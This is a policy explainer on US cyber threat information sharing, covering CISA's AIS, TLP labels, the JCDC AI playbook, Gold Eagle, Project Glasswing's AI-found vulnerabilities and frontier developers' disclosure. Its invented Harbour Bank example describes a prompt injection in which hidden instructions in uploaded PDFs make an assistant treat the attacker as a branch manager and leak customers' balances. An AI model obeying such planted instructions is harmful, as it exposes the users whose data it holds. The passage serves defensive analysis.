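Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is for threat information that a computer can use without a person reading it. A company installs software that describes each threat in a standard format called STIX and sends it to a CISA server using a standard called TAXII. The server then passes it on to the other participants. CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS* says the agency removes the sender's name by default. The service is free, and its users include companies, federal agencies, state governments, ISACs and foreign partners (CISA's *Cyber Threat Information Sharing (CTIS)* has the full list).

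If a power company reports a malicious address, a hospital's firewall can block it without anyone at the hospital knowing about the report. That speed helps against automated attacks, but the hospital learns very little about who is behind the address or whether the report is still current.

In *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity*, CISA acknowledged that speed was the priority in the early days of AIS, but that security staff now wanted context and precision more than volume. It planned to combine its threat intelligence services under a new programme, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform* reported that the agency later asked companies to bid for a first version of the platform.

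AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) criticised CISA for having no settled plan for the service if the 2015 Sharing Act expired. According to CyberScoop, CISA replied that it had no near-term plans to close AIS, whatever happened to the act. If the act lapses on 11 December, AIS will probably keep running, but fewer companies might be willing to send it information.

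### How far a report may travel

A company that shares a report usually wants some control over who reads it next. The sender typically does this by choosing a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it, such as the people on a call |
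| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams in the sector, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Traffic Light Protocol labels have no legal force of their own. Recipients follow them because a security team that leaks an AMBER report will probably not get another one. A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows has to ask the source, which can take days if the source's lawyers get involved. A cautious sender who chooses too strict a label can therefore keep a warning from the people who need it most.

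### The AI playbook

CISA set up the JCDC in 2021 so that its analysts and companies' security teams could plan and respond together. The JCDC's main contribution on AI is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump took office.

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June 2024, and Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco that September, with a simulated incident in the financial sector. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what information people would need to share after an AI incident that they wouldn't share after an ordinary one, and where companies and agencies could work together.

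The process in the playbook runs roughly as follows.

1. The company works out what it has. CISA distinguishes between early sharing, when a company has noticed something suspicious or a new trend, and a report of an actual incident or vulnerability.
2. The company fills in a checklist. For an incident, CISA wants to know what happened, how the company detected it, which AI systems and which users it affected, what technical traces the attackers left, and what the company has done in response. The company adds a TLP label and sends the report to the JCDC.
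3. CISA's analysts check the report, compare it with others and ask follow-up questions. They may bring in other agencies or companies, within the limits of the label.
4. CISA sends something back or passes something on. This might be a warning to likely victims, a technical alert for partners, a public advisory, or a call between the companies affected.

The most useful part is probably the question about AI systems. After an ordinary break-in, investigators mostly want to know which machines the intruder reached. When someone manipulates a chatbot, the machines may be working perfectly, and investigators need to know which model the company used, what data the model could reach and what somebody typed into it. A security team that has never handled such a case might not think to save this information.

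Sharing information under CISA's playbook is voluntary, so a company can leave parts of the checklist blank. CISA doesn't promise to reply within a set time. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the reports companies have sent this way, so it is hard to tell whether the playbook has changed what they do or whether few people read it.

### An invented example: the bank's assistant

The bank, the attack and the times in this example are invented. Harbour Bank has an AI assistant that looks up account details and reads documents that customers upload. On Monday morning an analyst discovers that it has been giving attackers customers' addresses and balances. The attackers had uploaded PDFs with hidden instructions to treat the uploader as a branch manager. The bank cuts off the assistant's access to account records within the hour.

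The bank's lawyers then take until Tuesday evening to approve a report. They remove customers' names, as the 2015 Sharing Act requires. They also remove the number of victims, which would embarrass the bank, and the bank's private instructions to the assistant, which they consider a trade secret. Removing the instructions does the most damage, because without them other banks can't tell whether the attack worked because of a weakness in the model or because Harbour Bank had set it up badly.

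On Tuesday night the bank sends the report to the financial sector's ISAC, labelled TLP:AMBER, and asks it to withhold the bank's name. The ISAC alerts its members on Wednesday morning. One member uses the same model, tries the hidden text on its own assistant and finds the same vulnerability by lunchtime. Another uses a different model, finds the text doesn't work and wrongly concludes that its assistant is safe, although a slightly reworded version would have worked.

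Neither member can forward the report to the company that developed the model, because AMBER allows sharing with a recipient's clients but not its suppliers. Harbour Bank can tell the developer because the information is its own, and it should have done so on Monday. The developer may be able to protect every bank that uses the model, which no single bank can do.

The bank's software has also sent the PDF files' fingerprints and the attackers' network addresses to CISA through AIS. Other participants receive them quickly and without the bank's name. These are the least useful parts of the report, because attackers can rent new addresses, and changing a single character in a PDF gives it a new fingerprint. The hidden text would be more valuable, but the 2021 version of STIX has standard fields for addresses and fingerprints and none for a prompt. The bank would have to send the text as a note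 or a custom field, which most firewalls would ignore.

On Wednesday the bank also sends the playbook's checklist to the JCDC. Suppose a hospital reported a similar trick the week before. The financial ISAC may not know about it, but a CISA analyst who sees both reports could realise that the attackers are working across sectors. If the only analyst who knows much about AI has left the agency, CISA might miss the connection.

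CISA spots the link after a week. It asks the bank and the hospital for permission to publish, removes identifying details, and issues a TLP:CLEAR advisory ten days after receiving the bank's report. The advisory warns that attackers are hiding instructions in documents and recommends limiting what AI assistants can look up. This is good advice, but the advisory leaves out the exact wording, which another company could have tested. A small credit union outside the ISAC receives only this version, a week and a half after the larger banks got theirs.

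In this example, the slow steps are the ones that need a person's judgement or permission, so faster software wouldn't help much. The bank could save a day by having its lawyers decide in advance what it may share, and CISA could save more by having enough analysts.

### What happened to the AI-ISAC?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI, which could have shortened some of these steps. The plan assigned the work to DHS, in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would have been the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A bank, a hospital and an AI developer could therefore all have belonged to it.

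By February 2026 the plan for an AI information-sharing center had got as far as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called it "pre-decisional" and knew of no timeline for a launch, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In early December, more than 16 months after the White House proposed the center, there was still no public sign of a launch.

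Part of the delay came from a reasonable worry about duplication. Andersen said the government didn't want to build something too similar to what companies already had. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own centre, had urged the use of existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has a point, since a bank that already reports to its ISAC, CISA and the FBI may not want to file a fourth report. But the existing centres are mostly organised by sector, and an attack on a widely used model can affect several sectors at once.

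The government can move faster when the White House wants it to. Gold Eagle launched six weeks after Trump ordered it. However, it collects software flaws, and Harbour Bank's problem, a trick that worked on a model, might not count as one.

### CISA after the cuts

CISA runs two of the main channels, and it lost about a third of its staff after January 2025. The cuts had a political origin. A source told Axios that Trump associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, although other agencies did.

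Information sharing suffered partly from lost contacts. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that the remaining staff seemed less free to work with them. Doug Levin, who runs an information sharing body for schools, told Cybersecurity Dive that people in CISA's state and regional offices were "simply not available to provide services anymore".

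It is less clear how much the flow of warnings fell. In Cybersecurity Dive's *‘Suspended animation’*, Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, called the effect a "minor hit" and said alerts from CISA and the FBI seemed to be slowing down a bit. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate in August 2026, partly because so little was known about the effects of the cuts. Most of the evidence so far is what partners have told reporters, often anonymously. Some experts also doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before the cuts, so its earlier performance is an imperfect baseline.

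Trump's executive order on AI gave CISA real work, including helping the Treasury with the clearinghouse. But this was a smaller role than CISA had under the earlier arrangement, when it had the central role in warning about exploitable flaws. CISA's leaders insisted that the agency still mattered. In June, Andersen told an audience that they could search the order for the agency's name and "see us all over" it, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

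The Super Intelligence Force further sidelined CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that Trump had assigned the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI companies. CISA was created to do similar work, but it had no visible part in the effort. A month later, experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with operators without the agency.

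On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even with those hires, the agency would have hundreds fewer staff than in January 2025, and new analysts need time to learn whom to contact at companies such as power utilities.

The same administration had proposed cutting $385 million and about 867 positions from CISA in its 2027 budget. Some of the cuts would fall on work with outside partners. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, wouldn't commit to asking for more money and promised to study the gaps first. Senator Elissa Slotkin objected that the cuts would hit programmes that warn utilities and states. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*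 reported her example that in July CISA had identified a threat to water systems and briefed people around the country. The example also suggests that the reduced agency could still get an urgent warning out.

CISA published a new strategy on 26 October and promised to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). A plan for carrying out the strategy is due within 180 days, or around late April 2027. Until then, companies can't be sure which of the agency's sharing services will grow or shrink.

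### Why operators built their own alliance

In February 2026 nine large companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI). They were JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T, Lumen Technologies and the energy companies Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The alliance replaced an informal group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives.

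The alliance's founders told Utility Dive they had two reasons for forming it. The older one was that each sector planned for emergencies on its own, even though banks need phone networks and phone networks need electricity. The newer one was that the government was pulling back, which Michele Guido, the alliance's executive director, called "a changing landscape". DHS had closed the CIPAC advisory council, and CISA was losing staff.

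The alliance's plan has four parts: mapping the sectors' shared dependencies, preparing for several disasters at once, supporting government operations against attackers, and advising on policy. Preparing for simultaneous disasters is the most unusual part. Guido wants to settle in advance who would make the key decisions if, for example, a major cyberattack hit a region during a natural disaster. The ISACs circulate warnings, but they aren't responsible for deciding which customers get power back first.

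The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) grew quickly. On 29 September it announced that it had nearly 50 member companies in six sectors, with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase as chair. Its technology members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their absence is a notable gap for a group that wants to understand the risks of large language models, although Google and Microsoft develop their own. Chief executives from another six sectors, including healthcare and food, joined in November.

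The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure published guidance on AI-driven attacks at the same time. In it, the alliance advises executives to decide which services to protect first, find out how fast they can fix a serious weakness, and prove through real tests that they can recover. It also recommends sharing lessons so that others can fix the same weakness, and says it keeps a two-way channel open with the ISACs. This doesn't yet show that any member has changed anything, but unlike most people who attend security meetings, chief executives can order the tests.

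The alliance can't replace the government. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that such groups lack official intelligence feeds and antitrust immunity. He is right about the intelligence, but the 2015 Sharing Act still gives members some antitrust protection. It gives them less for broader joint planning, and DHS's replacement for CIPAC won't solve this. DHS set up the new council without the liability protections that companies had valued in the old one, according to Health SystemCIO's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

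The alliance is also unlikely to include small operators, such as a town waterworks, because its founders wanted members with the resources to contribute. The founders did promise to consult small utilities and share what they learn. But the companies that most need free help from CISA are the least likely to get a call from Dimon. Weiss also warned that operators would be confused if the alliance duplicated or bypassed the ISACs.

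### The British alternative

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre deals with some of these problems through Industry 100, a scheme begun in 2017 that brings in people from banks, technology companies and other businesses to work part-time at the centre. The staff need security clearance, and their employers continue to pay them.

In the invented example, a secondee from another bank could have sat beside the government's analyst on Wednesday, tried to find out why the hidden text had worked, and told the analyst which details other banks would need. More of those details might then have stayed in the advisory. The JCDC has a similar purpose, but its members mostly take part from their own offices.

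The British approach has drawbacks too. A small company can't easily spare an engineer for a day a week, so the scheme probably favours large employers, just as the alliance does. Secondees may also learn about a competitor's weaknesses, which they must not take back to work. And the centre needs enough permanent staff to work alongside them, which CISA would struggle to provide at its present size.

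## How are software flaws found by AI pooled and fixed?

ISACs and CISA's sharing services mostly circulate news of attacks. Vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet normally go through a process that security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the company that makes the software or, if it is open source, its maintainers, who are often volunteers. The finder then keeps the flaw secret, usually for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Once the flaw is public, it normally gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

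This arrangement suited a time when serious flaws were hard to find. AI models now find them in bulk, but people still have to check most of the reports and write and test the patches, which customers then have to install. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with an early copy of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla employs engineers to fix flaws, but many open-source projects don't, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

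Once a patch is released, firms also need to install it quickly, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. In November, Google reported that at least one hacking operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 22 November 2026). The previous week's *Week in review* (2026) covered a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which 45 percent of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Their customers may be in more danger after a patch comes out than before, since attackers then know where to look.

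### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. They searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

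One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos built an attack on it that would have let a criminal forge a bank website's certificate. A visitor to the fake site would have seen nothing wrong, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. wolfSSL had a patch before Anthropic released the technical details.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws that looked serious in open-source software. About 90 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

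In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had served only a "small group" of organisations (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). It made sense to start with companies such as Microsoft, because one fix in a widely used product protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic also didn't want a powerful hacking tool to spread before it had better safeguards. But the choice left out most small software makers, hospitals and local utilities, as well as CISA. A water utility could benefit from a fix to Windows, but it couldn't have Mythos examine the unusual software that runs its pumps.

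Executive Order 14409 dealt with this problem in general terms. In it, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate" (Federal Register). In August, Anthropic began offering its business customers code scans by Mythos 5. They receive the results but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A company that buys a scan still needs a programmer to fix the flaws found. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

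### What Section 2(d) ordered

One company decides who takes part in Glasswing. Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a government counterpart, Gold Eagle, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA.

The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that teams don't search the same code, to find and validate vulnerabilities, and to help prioritize repairs and get the patches to users. The White House missed the deadline by 12 days. Shortly before the launch, an opinion piece in CyberScoop warned that the government might produce something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee".

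### A report's route through Gold Eagle

Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, an online platform, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that many people will go there first but expects them to use it when a flaw needs national coordination, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

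Gold Eagle's software then looks for duplicates. The government hasn't explained how, but *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts supporting CISA did this by hand before the launch. They searched existing CVE entries, old cases and publications, and opened a case only if the flaw was new. Software can search much faster, but a simple comparison may miss a match if two people describe the same flaw very differently.

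The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that it would validate the reports by using automation and AI to analyse them, rank them and pass them to its disclosure team, the CERT Coordination Center. Reports that meet CISA's disclosure requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). An analyst can then put the finder in touch with the software's maker.

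No formula for ranking flaws seems to be public. The best clue is CISA's directive to civilian agencies to rank repairs by demonstrable risk and by how easily attackers can exploit a flaw. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests that companies use the directive as a guide too, though they aren't required to follow it.

At the launch, a White House official said a team of industry and government engineers was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The team can write a patch, but usually only the software's maker or maintainer can add it to the official version.

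Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. A bank may choose not to report a flaw, the software's maker may decline the team's help, and a power company may leave the finished patch uninstalled.

### What the government has disclosed

In its launch statement, the White House (2026) described partners in open-source software and critical infrastructure but named none. Some of the gaps have since narrowed.

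| Question | At the launch in July | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the members? | No official list; Anthropic had said it would take part | There still seems to be no list |
| Who runs it from day to day? | Based in the Treasury, with no daily operator named | CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, and Carnegie Mellon handles intake |
| How does it protect the data? | Officials were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaks | Few public details |
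| How does it fit with CISA's existing work? | Not specified | It is an extra channel for AI-found flaws; traditional disclosure continues through VINCE |

At the July launch, officials promised to find, rank and patch flaws at a speed "never seen before". CISA's fact sheet of 14 August was much more modest, describing software that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. That part may have been ready first. But repair is the slow step, and so far Gold Eagle seems to help with it mainly by getting validated information to software makers and operators sooner.

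The process for reporting flaws has also changed. CISA set 17 September as the launch date for a new platform, VINCE-NT, and anyone who wants the agency to act on a report has had to use it since 17 November. Carnegie Mellon still accepts reports through the old portal, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. The notice on the form doesn't mention Gold Eagle, so a researcher with an AI-found flaw could reasonably be unsure which portal to use.

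### How large is the backlog?

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 up to 9 November. There were about 48,000 in all of 2025.

The total also rises when people and models look harder for flaws, so this doubling doesn't mean that software became twice as bad. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, but if that share holds steady, twice as many flaws will mean twice as many exploited ones.

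The CVE total also doesn't show how many flaws have patches. For AI-found flaws, the best public record is a ledger in which Anthropic tracks some of its open-source findings. Patrick Garrity reviewed the 2 November version in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger listed 7,349 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported. Removing duplicates and findings Anthropic had withdrawn left 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, and 193 were still waiting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

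Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, by the count on Anthropic's own dashboard. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked the review against that dashboard, which showed released patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws. The dashboard counts a patch whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Garrity thought that 217 fixes out of the nearly 38,000 findings the model had flagged, or 0.6 percent, looked like "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to the maintainers because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and it uses the lower of two counts of repairs.

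On 22 May the same dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The share with a patch therefore doubled from 6 to 12 percent in just over five months. But maintainers still fell further behind, as the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Not all of those 4,460 reports describe a real danger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic gives a much higher accuracy rate of 94.2 percent, but this covers only the roughly 17 percent of findings that outside firms had reviewed. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix.

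Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. The company had run short of people to check them, so the maintainers took on some of the checking. It isn't clear how many of these reports are among the 5,087.

The ledger also leaves out the many flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes alone outnumber all the ledger's entries marked fixed. None of these counts shows how many users installed the patches.

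Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries that he could credit to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would probably also be low if Glasswing had worked, because flaws that defenders find and patch early are less useful to attackers.

### What coordination could add

Garrity's count of duplicates is a good argument for a clearinghouse. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. He had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find them first. If so, several teams are spending time on the same flaws, and an attacker could find them too.

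Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse would have "real value if it is executed well". It could spare maintainers from reading false reports and send each fix to everyone who needs it. The government can also help rank flaws, because it has information that maintainers lack. If two flaws look equally serious, but intelligence agencies know that foreign hackers are targeting water systems that use one of the affected programs, officials could tell engineers to fix that program first.

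However, Moussouris said coordinated scanning works only on "the people inside the tent", while researchers elsewhere scan whatever they like. She also warned that the CERT Coordination Center couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In that case, Gold Eagle would add another queue before reports reached the maintainers' own.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to intervene. Several private schemes already exist. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chainguard started Athena with partners such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favours decentralised disclosure and cites Glasswing as a success.

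Glasswing's record supports this argument only in part. Private companies have become very good at finding flaws, and some, such as Mozilla, at fixing them. But neither they nor Gold Eagle has solved the problem of the volunteer who has 40 reports to handle on top of a full-time job. Gold Eagle could help by providing engineers to write and test patches, while sending more reports would make the problem worse.

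AI may also eventually speed up repairs. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them (Help Net Security). A bank might take that risk with a test machine, but a hospital would be unwise to take it with life-support equipment.

### A single store as a target

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a hacker. Moussouris called it a chance to "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of breaking into more than a thousand separate projects.

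Recent breaches support this worry, because they show that even agencies with a lot of security expertise can't promise to keep intruders out. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got into part of its network. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. No public evidence connects any of these breaches to Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon, not the Treasury, ran the original intake platform.

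Flaws can also leak without a break-in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that in October someone posted a flaw called php2shell on a public forum a day early, and that a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. The security company Akamai said that a researcher then published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew about it. Such leaks become more likely as Gold Eagle warns more banks and utilities before a patch is ready.

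Holding less information would make the clearinghouse less useful. On its reporting form, the CERT Coordination Center asks for technical details and, if possible, a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. Analysts need this material to validate reports and spot duplicates, but a thief would want it too. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the proof of concept once the software's maker has confirmed the flaw, and to warn operators early about which product is at risk without explaining how to attack it.

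### Flaws the government might want to keep

The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw can be valuable for breaking in. Section 2(d) requires the Treasury to consult the agency about the clearinghouse, but the order has no rule on whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before anyone fixes it. The government has a general procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but neither the order nor the launch statement covers how it applies to Gold Eagle.

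Keeping flaws secret has had serious consequences before. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, spread with a hacking tool widely reported to have been stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

The NSA would find it hard to hide a flaw that the finder has also reported to the software's maker, as most finders probably will. The greater risk is a loss of trust, because a researcher who merely suspects that officials keep useful flaws secret can avoid Gold Eagle altogether. The government could reduce that suspicion by promising to pass every report to the software's maker within a few days and publishing how often it did so.

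### No published results so far

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. No figures seem to have been published since then for reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed.

In August, Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful baseline would be how long it took, before the launch, to patch a reported flaw and then to install the patch at places such as water utilities. The number of reports received would be easier to publish, but it would mostly measure how many flaws AI models were finding.

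## What do AI developers disclose about their own models and incidents?

Gold Eagle collects flaws that AI finds in other people's software. AI developers also have information about their own models that outsiders can't easily get, such as which prompts defeat the safeguards, how well an unreleased model can hack, and what an agent did during tests. They share some of it with rivals, some with government testers before a release, and some with victims and the public after something goes wrong. US federal law doesn't require most of this disclosure, although California has begun to require some.

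### What rivals tell each other

In March 2025, all six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

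The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what members may share:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats to models, such as who is trying to break in and what traces they leave
- dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, and acting without supervision

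The agreement matters most for dangerous capabilities, because the 2015 Sharing Act mostly doesn't protect evaluation results. The forum has built its own legal and technical arrangements to protect members' trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. But a private agreement can't give anyone antitrust immunity, which is a good reason to keep its scope narrow.

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. If Google gives Meta a set of jailbreak prompts, for example, Meta may train its model to resist them or add them to its tests, but it may not use them to improve a paid feature. This limit would be hard to enforce, since the same engineers might do both kinds of work, but without it few companies would give useful material to a rival.

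The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum also credits the exchange with concrete security improvements, but neither account gives the number of reports or an example of a weakness that one company fixed thanks to another. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that shared nothing would face consequences.

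The forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified to a House subcommittee. They did not include xAI, which later signed the White House Accord, or any Chinese developer. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, was not a member either, so the exchange had no direct way to warn it. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

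### Pooling evidence of distillation

Someone can copy a model by distillation with little more than ordinary accounts and a huge number of questions. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* estimates that the copy could reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with much less computing power. The figure must depend heavily on the task and on how many answers the copier collects.

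On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Frontier Model Forum to fight distillation by Chinese companies. They share detection methods and evidence that customers have broken their terms of service, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary for companies that buy AI services.

Sharing this evidence helps because a careful copier spreads the work across companies. Suppose 300 accounts at each of the three companies ask a fairly normal number of coding questions. Each company alone would see little wrong, but if they compared payment records and found the same few cards behind all 900 accounts, the pattern would be obvious.

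The companies would want to stop distillation even if it were harmless, because it lets a competitor offer a similar product without paying for the research. The public also has an interest, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But a university team running a large benchmark can look much like someone distilling a model. If the companies shared a blacklist, the team could lose access to three leading models at once. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide whether to close an account would be fairer, and probably safer under antitrust law.

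### Testing before release

Government testers need a developer's cooperation to access a model before its release. In 2024 Anthropic let Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US institute that later became CAISI. They promised it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes planned to jointly suggest ways to make the models safer, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Working together can spare a developer from explaining the same problem twice and let each institute check the other's work.

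In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, which already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part. Classified testing is useful because a tester judging whether a model could help somebody build a weapon has to know which parts of its answer are right, and sometimes only officials with a security clearance are allowed to know that. A developer can't do this test properly by itself, so cooperating is in its own interest.

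CAISI's position is fairly weak because it has no permanent basis in law and can't stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. A company that gives CAISI access to its most valuable unreleased model would want to know who will be responsible for it next year.

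### An unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 created a separate route for models with strong hacking abilities. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, outlines the process.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test and threshold.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
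3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
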